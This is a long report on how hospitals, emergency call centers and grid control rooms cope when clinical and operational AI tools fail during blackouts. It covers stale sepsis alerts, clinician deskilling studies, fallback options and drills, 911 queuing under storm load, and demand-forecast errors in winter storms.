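A blackout can easily cause the second kind of failure, in which the tool keeps running but stops receiving data. The server may have generator power while a network switch between the ward and the server does not. Or the record system may go down, leaving nurses to write vital signs on paper, which the tool cannot read. Many models fill in a missing value with the last known one or a typical one. Lactate, for example, is a blood chemical that often rises in sepsis. If a patient's lactate is high but the reading is missing, a model that assumes a normal value will score the patient too low. A test alert will still go through if its data come from the server itself, so staff can detect this failure only by checking how old each patient's own readings are.

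Imaging triage can also fail without an obvious sign. When it stops, scans appear on the radiologist's list in the order the technicians took them, so the list looks as it would on a day without emergencies.

When the data come back, the tool may work through the backlog and page nurses about readings that are three hours old. Or it may skip the gap and mistake a pulse that rose gradually over five hours for a sudden jump. Some models have learned from past records that doctors order more tests for sicker patients. After a gap with no recorded tests, such a model may rate all patients as healthier than they are.

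### What past outages show

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and staff had to repair each one by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses to detect ransomware attacks, so they could see which services went offline. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), they report disruptions at 759 (34 percent) of the 2,232 hospitals with usable data. All the organizations in their sample used Epic's health records software.

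The researchers then tried to identify the purpose of each of 1,098 interrupted services. They judged that 239 directly concerned patient care, including staff access to records, imaging systems and fetal monitoring. For 631, they could not identify a purpose or found none that mattered to patients. At 52 hospital organizations, the outside connection to the record system stopped responding for a median of 5.1 hours. Of the services whose recovery they timed, 58 percent were back within six hours and 8 percent took more than 48 hours.

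These scans came from outside the hospitals, so they could not show whether nurses worked around the problem or whether any patients were harmed. Tully and colleagues did not look for AI tools, but they thought some doctors had probably lost automated decision support, a category that includes sepsis alerts.

Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, interviewed 16 staff at an English hospital that had lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks. The hospital recorded no harm to patients, but staff disagreed strongly about how close it had come to a serious incident. There was formal guidance for the outage, but staff mostly relied on workarounds they made up themselves. The interviews took place two to five months later, so the researchers could collect opinions and memories but not count errors.

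*Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a study in which patients who had surgery during record-system downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room than other patients and stayed 4% longer in the hospital afterward. For a two-hour operation and a five-day stay, that would mean about 12 extra minutes and five extra hours. Longer outages are harder to study because few hospitals describe them. When the record system in a Swedish county of 457,000 people broke down for several days, researchers there were surprised at how few accounts of such breakdowns they could find in the medical literature, according to *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*.

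None of these studies measured the loss of AI in a power failure, and it is hard to say whether the effects would be milder or worse than the ones they found. A hospital that loses only its sepsis alerts still has its records, so it should fare better than hospitals did in the CrowdStrike outage. But a blackout also stops elevators, keeps staff at home and brings in patients whose home oxygen machines have stopped. Better data may come from ECRI, a US patient-safety organization that began collecting reports of clinical AI errors and malfunctions in August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*).

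### Whether clinicians lose the skill

A fallback depends on staff still being able to do the task themselves. *81% of Doctors Now Use AI, But Who Owns the Liability?* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 88 percent of physicians in the AMA survey were concerned that AI could erode skills, and that the worry was strongest among those in their first ten years of practice. The best evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search. No hospital would do routine colonoscopies in a blackout, but researchers can measure performance by counting the adenomas found.

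*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that began using AI in colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The centers switched it on or off according to the date, so the same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, still did some without it. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4 percent (145 of 648).

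The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre España (2025) that the extra workload could explain the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, lists seasonal variation and a change in the mix of patients as other possible causes. Examinations with the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, The Hospitalist reported, which is still below the figure from before the AI arrived. The doctors' own searching may have become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, but after only three months, something else that lowered detection in both groups seems likely to explain at least part of the drop.

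One letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), argued that doctors may simply shift their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably does one part, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. Another letter cited an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI help, as if waiting for the software to show them where to look. Budzyń and his coauthors replied that they had designed their study to raise a hypothesis and that the question needed proper trials.

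A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since tested it more directly. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
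|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, so a drop that large is unlikely among the Norwegian doctors, but a smaller one remains possible. The result for the less experienced doctors is weaker because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

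Japanese data also suggest that doctors who use AI do not lose skill. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a center that had AI in half its rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors with high detection rates kept improving, and those with low rates stayed about the same. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI (31 against 16) and suggested that the software may distract them with trivial growths. Okumura's group responded in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and the tumors too large for anyone to need help finding them.

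Losing the tool's help matters even if nobody's skill has declined. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI raised adenoma detection among doctors at every skill level in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Without the AI, those doctors would presumably return to their earlier rates. The evidence so far justifies having staff practice regularly without AI, but not keeping AI away from them. None of it concerns nurses' ability to recognize sepsis, which may fade differently.

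### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paper forms | Printing, storage and hours of typing afterward | Staff cannot find the forms, or need past results that exist only in the record |
| Older score that nurses add up by hand | A few minutes per patient and yearly training | Nobody has time to take the readings, or the score sits only inside the record system |
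| Smaller model on site | A server, maintenance and testing against the main model | It depends on the same network switch, data feed or server room as the main model |
| More staff | Overtime and an up-to-date call list | Roads close, or every ward needs people at once |

When AI alerts stop, staff need another way to judge which patients need urgent attention, as well as paper forms to record it. An older score is usually the best starting point. In Britain, nurses use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. It gives zero to three points for each of six readings (breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature) and two more points if the patient is receiving oxygen. A total of 5 calls for an urgent review and 7 for an emergency response. The table fits on a pocket card. The score leaves out laboratory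 results and the patient's history, which an AI model may use, and it misses changes between readings.

Paper suits notes and patient messages, which can wait a day. For prescribing and looking up results, a small backup program may work better. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its information system for 90 minutes from 2 a.m. and gave staff an emergency lookup program and a separate prescribing program. During the shutdown, 260 people used the lookup program, and staff issued 22 prescriptions, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds from order to completion. The hospital had warned its departments and chosen the quietest hours, so these times are a best case. A backup program also needs its own copy of the patient data, which is only as current as its last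 update.

For a hospital whose main tool runs in the cloud, the most attractive backup is a smaller model on site, since nurses keep getting alerts in the same way. But the smaller model will have a different error rate and may page nurses twice as often, or half as often, as the main tool. The hospital can measure the difference in advance by running both for a month and comparing their alerts. If the smaller model is nearly as good, the hospital might use it all the time and avoid the switch.

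Extra staff can cover for almost any AI tool, but a sudden grid collapse leaves no time to call them in, and nurses borrowed from the next ward are needed there because it has lost the same tool. Replacing live translation may require a contract for telephone interpreters, which also depends on a working phone line.

### AI that works offline

Some clinical AI is designed to run without the internet. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended software as an alternative to human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. Many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists. Many of their clinics also have poor internet connections, so some of these programs run on a laptop or a small box beside the X-ray machine. The software scores each image, and the clinic sends everyone who scores above a chosen threshold for a laboratory sputum test.

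This arrangement suits clinics that face load shedding. South Africa's power utility, Eskom, imposed it on most days of 2023, typically for two to four hours at a time. Suppose a clinic screens 15 people an hour, its portable X-ray machine takes 100 images on one charge, and its laptop runs for 6 hours. Screening can continue for

T = min(100/15, 6) = 6 hours

which is longer than a single cut. On a day with two four-hour cuts, the clinic has to recharge both devices in between.

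In a power cut, the sputum test that follows the X-ray is likely to stop first. The usual rapid test takes up to two hours in a machine that runs on mains power, and a cut partway through spoils the run. The clinic would then have people with suspicious X-rays whom it could not test that day, and some of them would not come back. A battery for the test machine may help such a clinic more than a better X-ray model.

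Offline tools have disadvantages. A vendor that hosts a model for many clinics can see when scores suddenly shift at one of them, perhaps because of a damaged detector. Nobody monitors a program on a laptop this way, and it may go years without an update, so the clinic should check it regularly against a set of X-rays with known diagnoses.

A hospital can use the same approach for a few cloud tools. Some translation apps let staff download languages in advance, and some note-takers can store a recording on the phone and draft the note once the connection returns. It makes sense to start with the tools a hospital can do without for only minutes.

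### Running a drill

Switching off a tool that protects patients carries some risk, so the drill needs a safeguard. One way is to leave the alert tool running but send its pages to a senior nurse outside the ward, while the ward's own screens go blank and its team works from the fallback. If the tool flags a patient and the team has not acted within 15 minutes, the senior nurse steps in and the drill ends for that patient. The hospital also gets a record of what the team caught, what it missed, and what it found that the tool did not.

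A drill with a blank screen tests only the easiest failure. To test the harder one, the organizers can freeze the ward's display, so that the scores look normal but stop changing, and time how long staff take to notice. They should tell staff that a drill will happen that week, but not which day. If nobody notices within an hour, the hospital needs an alarm for old data and should not blame the nurses.

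The drill should take place at night at least once, with temporary staff on duty, and should continue through the restart. Observers can record when the first patient got a score added up by hand, how many scores contained arithmetic mistakes, and how long it took to enter the paper readings. They should also watch for workarounds, such as those the English staff invented when they lost their pathology system. A workaround that keeps reappearing in drills is a good candidate for inclusion in the official procedure.

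Drills test the procedure, but they are too short to maintain skills. To do that, van de Sande and colleagues propose regular work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Such audits need many cases. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase of their study for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. A small hospital that audits 50 cases a year would have to pool its results with others to avoid mistaking chance variation for a decline in skill.

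### A ward without alerts for six hours

In an imaginary hospital, patients on a 28-bed ward wear wireless sensors that send readings to a sepsis tool on a server in the building. Because the tool monitors patients between rounds, nurses take a full set of readings only every six hours, including at 9 p.m. and 3 a.m. At 10 p.m. a storm cuts grid power. The generator starts, and the lights and the server stay on, but the network switch that carries the sensor readings is on a circuit without generator power. An electrician finds the problem at 4 a.m.

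The display shows the 10 p.m. scores all night. One patient, a man with pneumonia who is breathing room air, is getting worse. His NEWS2 points are in parentheses.

| | 9 p.m. | 11 p.m. | Midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 (0) | 21 (2) | 23 (2) |
| Oxygen level | 96% (0) | 95% (1) | 93% (2) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 116 (0) | 108 (1) | 99 (2) |
| Pulse | 94 (1) | 104 (1) | 114 (2) |
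| Temperature | 37.8°C (0) | 38.3°C (1) | 38.6°C (1) |
| Alertness | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) |
| Total | 1 | 6 | 9 |

If nobody realizes that the tool has stopped, a nurse will probably next take a full set of the man's readings at 3 a.m., four hours after his score called for an urgent review. If an alarm instead sounds when sensor readings are 30 minutes old, the charge nurse hands out the paper forms at 10:30 p.m. A set of readings takes about six minutes, so five nurses and assistants can check all 28 patients in a little over half an hour. They start with the patients who had the highest scores at 10 p.m., because the frozen display is still a fair guide to who was sickest then. One of them reaches the man with pneumonia at 11 p.m., gives him a score of 6 and calls a doctor.

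Suppose six patients score 5 or more and need readings every hour until 3 a.m. The ward takes 28 sets of readings in the first round, then 24 more for those six patients and 22 for the others at 3 a.m., or 74 in all. Without the outage it would have taken 28, so the outage adds 46 sets, or about 4.6 hours of work. The night team can probably absorb that by putting off other tasks. If ten wards lose the tool, the extra work comes to 46 hours, and the hospital would need about eight more people from 10:30 p.m. to 4 a.m. Plugging the network switch into a generator outlet beforehand would cost much less.

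At 4 a.m. the sensors send their stored readings all at once, and the tool produces an alert based on the 11 p.m. condition of the man with pneumonia. The charge nurse has already asked IT to hold the tool's pages to avoid a flood of outdated alerts. Staff type in each patient's latest paper readings, which takes 56 minutes at two minutes per patient, and compare the tool's new scores with their own. Paging resumes at about 5 a.m., an hour after the repair. The day shift enters the other 46 sets of readings, with the times when the nurses took them, so that the tool does not treat a midnight pulse as a morning one.

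## Answering emergency calls when AI tools fail in a blackout

When a blackout disables an emergency call center's AI tools, the center usually also gets more calls, because people are calling about the blackout, whereas a hospital ward that loses its AI still has the same patients.

### The path of a call and where AI comes in

When someone in the United States dials 911, the phone network must choose among thousands of local call centers. In older systems, a special switch looks up the caller's location in a table and sends the call to the right center, usually over dedicated lines. Newer systems, called Next Generation 911, carry calls as data over a private state or regional network. Software on that network uses a digital map to find the right center for the caller's location, and can send the call elsewhere if that center is offline or overloaded. The Federal Communications Commission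 (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, describes both designs in its June 2026 order on 911 reliability, *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)*.

A call-taker at the center confirms the location, asks what has happened and types the answers into dispatch software. A dispatcher then sends crews by radio. AI can help at several points.

| Where AI works | What it does | When it stops |
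|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency line | A voice agent answers questions and passes anything dangerous to a person | Calls go to staff, or ring unanswered if nobody set a default route |
| Transcription | Writes out the call as it happens | The call-taker types notes and replays the recording |
| Translation | Turns the caller's words into English and back | The call-taker adds a human interpreter to the line |
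| Triage prompts | Suggests the next question or flags phrases such as "not breathing" | The call-taker follows a printed protocol |
| Dispatch suggestions | Recommends which crews to send | The dispatcher chooses from a map or status board |

Many centers first use AI on the non-emergency line, where mistakes usually do less harm. In La Crosse and Waukesha counties in Wisconsin, a voice agent called Ava has taken more than 50,000 calls since May 2025, according to Hoodline's *AI Takes the Call as Waukesha and La Crosse Offload 911 Chatter* (2026). In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call-taker brought in during a critical staffing shortage handled more than 35,000 calls within months, CBS News reported in *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). The center for the Salt Lake Valley planned to start using an AI agent on December 4, 2026, according to KSL's *AI agent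 coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

For staffing, the share of calls that AI takes matters more than the total. In San Diego County, it diverted nearly 20 percent of non-emergency calls in its first weeks, according to Government Technology's *San Diego Sheriff Taps AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). In trials in Fort Worth, Texas, it handled about 26 percent of 12,000 calls, according to a summary of a city presentation on the website Citizen Portal. Fairfax County, Virginia (2025), found that more than 30 percent of calls to its non-emergency line were simple questions or requests for information. Officials who run the systems supplied these figures, and they can count the calls an AI took more easily than the callers it misunderstood.

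In a pilot, Fort Worth's center transcribed 1.7 million calls and translated more than 10,000, about 0.6 percent. Losing translation would affect few callers, but some of them would be unable to explain their emergency at all.

New Orleans uses an AI agent to answer some 911 calls, according to *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026). The agent answers only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 meters of an already reported crash. It asks whether the call is about that crash, and any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. These limits reduce the risk of turning away a new emergency, but they also mean that the agent works only during surges, when losing it would do the most harm.

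### Calls in the Iberian blackout

In a blackout, people call because they are stuck in elevators, because cars have collided at dark traffic lights, or because a relative's oxygen machine has stopped. Many others call to find out what is going on. Home phones that run over fiber or cable stop working when the house loses power, and mobile towers fail as their batteries run out. Calls may therefore jump in the first hours and fall later, even though people still need as much help.

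On April 28, 2025, the emergency number 112 in Andalusia received 2,002 calls between noon and 1 p.m. and 3,581 in the next hour, according to The Olive Press' *Calls to emergency services rose 500% in Andalucia during Spain's blackout* (2025). At three minutes a call, answering the second hour's calls would have kept 179 people continuously busy. Catalonia's 112 line took 13,177 calls during the outage, Catalan News (2025) reported. Madrid's 112 line opened 5,872 cases by 10 a.m. the next day, and the region's medical emergency service took 4,500 calls, according to the regional government's *Díaz Ayuso anuncia que ayer y hoy no computarán para las gestiones* (2025).

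Most of the extra callers wanted information. They nearly overwhelmed 112 in several provinces and blocked some urgent calls, regional spokespeople told TodoAlicante (2025). Many centers responded with a recorded message asking people to call only in an emergency. An AI agent could have answered the callers' questions if it had still been running and someone had supplied the answers. In Asturias, by contrast, calls to the ambulance service fell slightly, possibly because phone outages kept people from getting through.

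### Hurricane Helene

Hurricane Helene tested North Carolina's modern 911 network in September 2024. On September 27, call centers in the affected part of the state received 20,400 calls, compared with 2,974 on the same date a year earlier, according to the North Carolina 911 Board's *Hurricane Helene, September 2024 After Action Report* (2025). Wind and floods had also destroyed many of the lines that connect call centers to the network. At the peak, calls to 19 centers were going to 23 others elsewhere in the state.

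Rerouting got 911 calls answered. When line damage kept calls from reaching Madison County's center for nearly a month, call-takers in Chatham County, more than 225 miles away, answered them. But they had to tell Madison County where to send help. Many centers tried the state radio system, which became so congested that it was sometimes unusable. Staff improvised with shared online documents, chat channels, the state police computer system and personal phones.

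The Board found no challenges in its own performance in any of the four areas it reviewed. That assessment is generous because it covers the delivery of calls but not what happened to the information afterward. The Board's statement that no 911 call went unanswered applies only to callers who could get a dial tone.

The Board acknowledged the gap in its April 2026 *911 Call and Data Interoperability Resiliency Compendium* and set out several remedies, one of which uses AI. Software from RapidSOS will transcribe and summarize each call at the center that answers it and show the text to the center that sends the crew. The Board expects to finish installing the software by the end of 2026 and plans satellite links so that staff can use it on laptops when ground lines are down. The Board is also giving centers push-to-talk radios that work over mobile networks, Wi-Fi or satellite. The radios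 matter because the transcripts still depend on RapidSOS's servers. Call-takers should also read the address back to the caller, since a dispatcher 225 miles away can easily miss a wrong house number in a neat summary.

### Outages with the power on, and the rules

Emergency call service also fails in good weather. On September 25, 2025, cuts to fiber lines stopped 911 calls in parts of Mississippi, Louisiana and Alabama for almost three hours, according to the Associated Press's *AT&T attributes mass 911 outages in 3 states to fiber cuts* (2025). The FCC found that an AT&T wireless failure in February 2024 lasted more than 12 hours and blocked more than 25,000 attempts to reach 911 (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024). In Spain, an update to Telefónica's fixed network knocked out 112 in several regions three weeks after the blackout, according to El Cronista's *Apagón masivo de internet en toda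 España*.

The FCC wrote its first 911 reliability rules in 2013, after violent thunderstorms in June 2012 left four 911 centers in northern Virginia without any service and eleven in West Virginia unable to receive calls for up to 12 hours. The rules covered circuit separation, backup power and monitoring. The June 2026 order extends them to companies that carry, combine or convert calls for Next Generation 911. FCC chairman Brendan Carr wrote in his statement that calls to 911 "should always go through", but the order requires less than that.

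| Part of the network | What the 2026 rules ask for |
|---|---|
| Older exchange that serves a call center directly | 24 hours of backup power at full load |
| Older exchange that contains the routing switch | 72 hours |
| Newer location and routing systems | Uninterrupted power and automatic switchover to a distant backup |
| Long-distance carriers of mixed traffic and companies that combine 911 calls | Separate routes, but no backup power requirement |
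| The call center itself | Nothing |

Companies have 18 months to meet the new benchmarks once the FCC announces a start date, or they may use other reasonable measures instead. The FCC first proposed that newer networks eliminate all single points of failure. Companies objected that calls take changing routes that nobody can fully trace, so the final rule requires only that they reasonably reduce the risk. Colorado's utility regulator asked for more than 72 hours of backup power, but the FCC found no basis for it in the evidence submitted.

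The order also leaves out software faults. NENA, the association of 911 professionals, called them the most common cause of failure in the newer networks, though it later withdrew its request for a rule and asked for a separate investigation.

The rules cover a service if its failure would impede the routing, delivery or transfer of 911 calls. Transcription and translation tools don't perform these functions, so the rules appear not to cover them, although the EU's AI Act treats software that sorts emergency calls as high-risk. A center that wants its AI vendor to have 24 hours of backup power has to put that in the contract.

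### What happens to the queue

Suppose a center has ten call-takers who spend three minutes on each call, so together they can handle 200 calls an hour. On an ordinary evening 120 calls arrive each hour, and AI takes 30 percent of them, leaving 84 for staff. Thirty percent is a high estimate, because the figures from San Diego, Fort Worth and Fairfax count only non-emergency calls.

A storm then doubles the calls to 240 an hour. If the AI still works, staff get 168 of them and can keep up, since they can answer 200 an hour. If it is down, they get all 240 and fall behind by 40 calls an hour. After three hours 120 people are waiting, and the next caller waits 120/200 of an hour, or 36 minutes.

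Keeping up is not the same as answering quickly. The usual benchmark is to answer 90 percent of 911 calls within 15 seconds, which Milwaukee's center says it has met for 18 months running, according to the journalist Jeramey Jannene. The share of callers who wait longer than t seconds is roughly

C × e^(−(N − A)t / 180)

where N is the number of call-takers, A is the average number of them needed at once, 180 is the length of a call in seconds, and C is the chance that a new caller finds everyone busy. For 168 calls an hour, A is 168 × 3/60 = 8.4, and a standard queuing formula called Erlang C puts C at about 0.50. With t = 15, the result is 0.44, so only 56 percent of callers get an answer in time. The formula assumes that calls arrive at random and that nobody hangs up.

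The table applies it to a center with ten call-takers and to one that has cut its shift to eight because AI takes so many calls.

| | Calls for staff per hour | Ten call-takers | Eight call-takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening, AI working | 84 | 99% answered in 15 seconds | 95% |
| Ordinary evening, AI down | 120 | 93% | 70% |
| Storm, AI working | 168 | 56% | Falls behind by 8 calls an hour |
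| Storm, AI down | 240 | Falls behind by 40 calls an hour | Falls behind by 80 calls an hour |

On ordinary evenings, eight people with AI beat the benchmark, so the staffing cut causes no visible problem until the AI stops. The backlog then grows twice as fast as it would with ten people, and after three hours the wait is 90 minutes. A manager should set the minimum shift from the second row of the table, as if the AI did not exist. The staff whose time the AI frees can train, review calls or work the radio.

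Real centers answer 911 lines first, so emergency callers would wait less than these averages. But some people with an emergency dial the non-emergency number, and without AI nobody finds out until a person picks up. Losing the other tools also makes each call longer. If typing notes by hand adds 30 seconds, ten call-takers can handle only 171 calls an hour and fall behind by 69 every hour. Some may not be free to answer, because radio traffic also rises in a storm and some dispatchers handle both. In Sparks, Nevada, each dispatcher works a radio channel while taking calls, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*.

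Call centers cannot quickly reverse a staffing cut. Of the 144 trainees Los Angeles hired in 2024 to answer police calls, only 66 had fully qualified when the city compiled *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times*, and 28 more were expected to qualify by the end of 2025.

Even a full shift may not be enough. Without AI, meeting the benchmark at 240 calls an hour would take 17 people. A nearly sevenfold rise, like the one in North Carolina, would bring more than 800 calls an hour. If AI handled 30 percent of them, more than 570 would still be left for ten people who can handle 200. In a disaster of that size, help from other centers matters far more than whether the AI works.

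### Warnings and sensors during a power shutoff

Some AI systems detect emergencies before anyone calls. In dry, windy weather, California utilities shut off some power lines to keep them from starting wildfires. The outages make it harder for residents to report a fire by phone, so cameras become more important. The University of California San Diego runs a network of more than 1,000 cameras. Software scans the pictures for smoke and alerts fire dispatchers, who look at the image before sending anyone.

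Many cameras stand on mountaintop radio towers and use grid power backed by batteries or generators, while others rely on solar panels. Suppose a camera and its radio link draw 40 watts, or 960 watt-hours a day. A battery that can deliver 2,400 watt-hours lasts 60 hours without sun, and smoke can dim the sun for days. Every relay between the mountain and the data center also needs backup power. When a link fails, the last clear picture may stay on the dispatcher's screen, so the cameras need the same alarm for old data that a ward's sepsis scores need.

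River gauges depend less on the local grid. The US Geological Survey's gauges typically run on batteries with solar panels and send their readings by satellite, although a flood may wash them away. Forecasting models, including Google's AI flood forecasts, run in distant data centers and can keep working through a local blackout. The warning is often the weakest part of the system, because a phone alert needs a working tower and a charged phone. Towns in flood zones therefore also need battery-powered sirens, weather radios and people who will knock on doors.

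People going door to door need to know which homes to visit first. A portable oxygen concentrator runs for two to eight hours on its battery, and many home models have no battery. At least one person died in Spain's blackout when a home ventilator failed. The US health department's emPOWER program uses Medicare claims to count the people in each area who depend on powered equipment, and it can give health officials names and addresses in an emergency. Utilities keep their own lists. Both sources miss people who have moved or never registered.

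An AI voice agent could make the first calls to 300 people within minutes, while one person making two-minute calls would need ten hours. Anyone who does not answer may have a dead phone and should be among the first to get a visit. Before a planned shutoff, staff should print the call list, sorted by how long each person's battery lasts.

### What a center can do in the first hour

The quickest fallback is a recorded message like the Spanish one, stored on the center's own phone equipment. It should say what has happened and tell callers to stay on the line if someone is in danger. Staff should also set a default route in advance, so that calls to a failed voice agent go to a person instead of ringing at the vendor. Both measures take effect within seconds and work without AI.

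Call-takers can then switch to printed protocol cards, which list the questions for each kind of emergency and give instructions such as how to do chest compressions. The cards need no power, but call-takers must have practiced with them to use them well. In Spain, some ambulance crews had older radios as a backup but did not know how to use them. Practicing for an hour a month with the cards and paper maps, with the AI prompts off, would also show managers how much longer calls take without the software.

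The center can send its overflow calls to other centers within minutes. In the example, four partner centers could absorb the excess of 40 calls an hour by taking ten each. North Carolina requires each center to have one backup and encourages four or more, according to APCO International's *2024 Hurricane Helene*. As with backup data centers, at least one should be well outside the region, and the agreement should specify how partners will send back call details if the radio is full.

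Local models can transcribe and translate calls on a server in the building, replacing some cloud tools, but staff lose them if they have to evacuate. A cloud voice agent can keep answering routine questions after a flood closes the center, as long as callers can reach it, but it still needs a working line to a person for anything urgent. A center that can afford both should run transcription locally and leave the voice agent in the cloud.

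Off-duty staff take longest to arrive. They may also be impossible to call, so under a standing rule, the people on that week's list should come in without waiting for a call if the power is out across town for more than 30 minutes. The center should ask them beforehand which roads they would take and who would look after their children.

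## Checking AI forecasts and advice in the grid control room

Some of the blackouts that leave nurses and dispatchers without AI begin with a bad forecast in a grid control room, where AI now produces many of the forecasts. A grid operator decides a day or more ahead which power plants to run. If it underestimates demand, it may discover the error too late to start more plants.

### What AI does in a control room

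| Task | What AI does | What people or conventional software do |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Predicts hourly load from the weather, the calendar and recent load | Forecasters adjust it, and operators decide how much extra generation to order |
| Wind and solar forecast | Turns weather forecasts into the expected output of each plant | Operators decide how much backup to hold |
| Outage scheduling | Searches and sorts maintenance requests | Engineers simulate the grid without the equipment, then approve or refuse |
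| Operator assistant | Answers typed questions about alarms and grid data | The operator decides and gives the order |
| Choosing which plants to run | Still experimental | Optimization software finds the cheapest safe combination |

Some utilities have forecast demand with neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, since the 1990s. The other uses are more recent. California's grid operator announced in July 2025 that it would try out Genie, a program that searches outage reports for its engineers.

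Conventional software still does the fastest work. One program adjusts power plants' output every few seconds to hold the grid's frequency steady. Another solves the network's equations every few minutes to check whether losing any one line would overload the others. Automatic relays can shed load, but otherwise only a human operator can order it.

EPRI (2026), the power industry's research institute, demonstrated several assistants in March. One of them, aLLarMa, lets an operator ask in plain English which alarms went off in a given hour or which keep switching on and off. It fetches the answer from a database, and a language model explains it. The software can run on a laptop in the control room without an internet connection. EPRI says that keeping the data separate from the language model eliminates hallucinations (invented answers). The design can't guarantee this, because the model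 could still misread the question and fetch the wrong records.

EPRI's Raphson assistant for planning engineers proposes a study and sets up the simulations once the study is approved. EPRI also ran a competition from November 2025 to March 2026, using Irish grid data, to test whether AI could speed up the choice of which plants to run.

### Why extreme weather is the hard case

A forecasting model learns from past days, and few of those were extreme. A region may have had four severe winter storms in ten years, each with a different mix of wind, ice and holidays. The grid has also changed since the older storms. A model trained on Virginia's cold weather in 2019 learned from a much smaller system. In the part of PJM that covers most of the state, the winter peak in 2025–26 was 45 percent higher than in 2019–20, largely because of data centers, according to the EIA's *Commercial electricity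 sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026).

People also change their habits in a storm. PJM must publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures later, between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., and demand peaks between 7 and 9 a.m. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) adds that nobody collects closure notices in one place or in one format, and that remote work has made closures more common.

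Sensors can also fail. Ice can jam the wind gauges at a wind farm, and a broken link can stop readings from a substation. If the model fills the gap with a typical value, as some sepsis tools do, it will be wrong when conditions are unusual.

Load shedding distorts demand records because meters measure what customers used, not what they would have used. At the worst point of Winter Storm Uri in 2021, ERCOT had cut about 20,000 MW of load in Texas, so the records show only moderate demand in some of the coldest hours. A model trained on those readings could learn that demand falls in extreme cold. Before training, analysts have to add back an estimate of the missing load, including for hours when customers were paid to cut back or data centers disconnected on their own. Demand also overshoots when power returns after an outage, because many heaters run at once.

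### Forecasts in Winter Storms Elliott and Fern

PJM's demand forecast was roughly 6 percent too low when Winter Storm Elliott hit the eastern United States in December 2022. It had forecast a peak of about 127,000 MW for December 23, and demand reached about 135,000 MW. Power plant failures caused more trouble than the forecast error. Romero Luna (2026) reports in *Winter Storm Fern*, a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor, that equipment problems alone took 28,000 MW offline in PJM at the worst point. PJM avoided load shedding, but some operators farther south did not. Federal staff slides reproduced by Heins (2023), in *FERC-NERC-Regional Entity Joint Inquiry into Winter Storm Elliott*, describe unprecedented plant outages during winter peaks in demand.

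By contrast, PJM's peak forecasts were too high during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. PJM repeatedly forecast a record winter peak, above 143,700 MW, but demand peaked at 140,049 MW on January 29. The table compares that peak with PJM's January 22 forecast and later ones reported in PA Environment Daily's *PJM Continues Cold Weather Operations, Projects Breaking Winter Peak Demand Record* (2026).

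| Day | Date of forecast | Forecast peak | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | January 22 | 147,347 MW | At least 7,298 MW (5.2%) |
| January 28 | January 27 | 144,400 MW | At least 4,351 MW (3.1%) |
| January 29 | January 27 | 145,300 MW | 5,251 MW (3.7%) |
| January 30 | January 27 | 148,000 MW | At least 7,951 MW (5.7%) |

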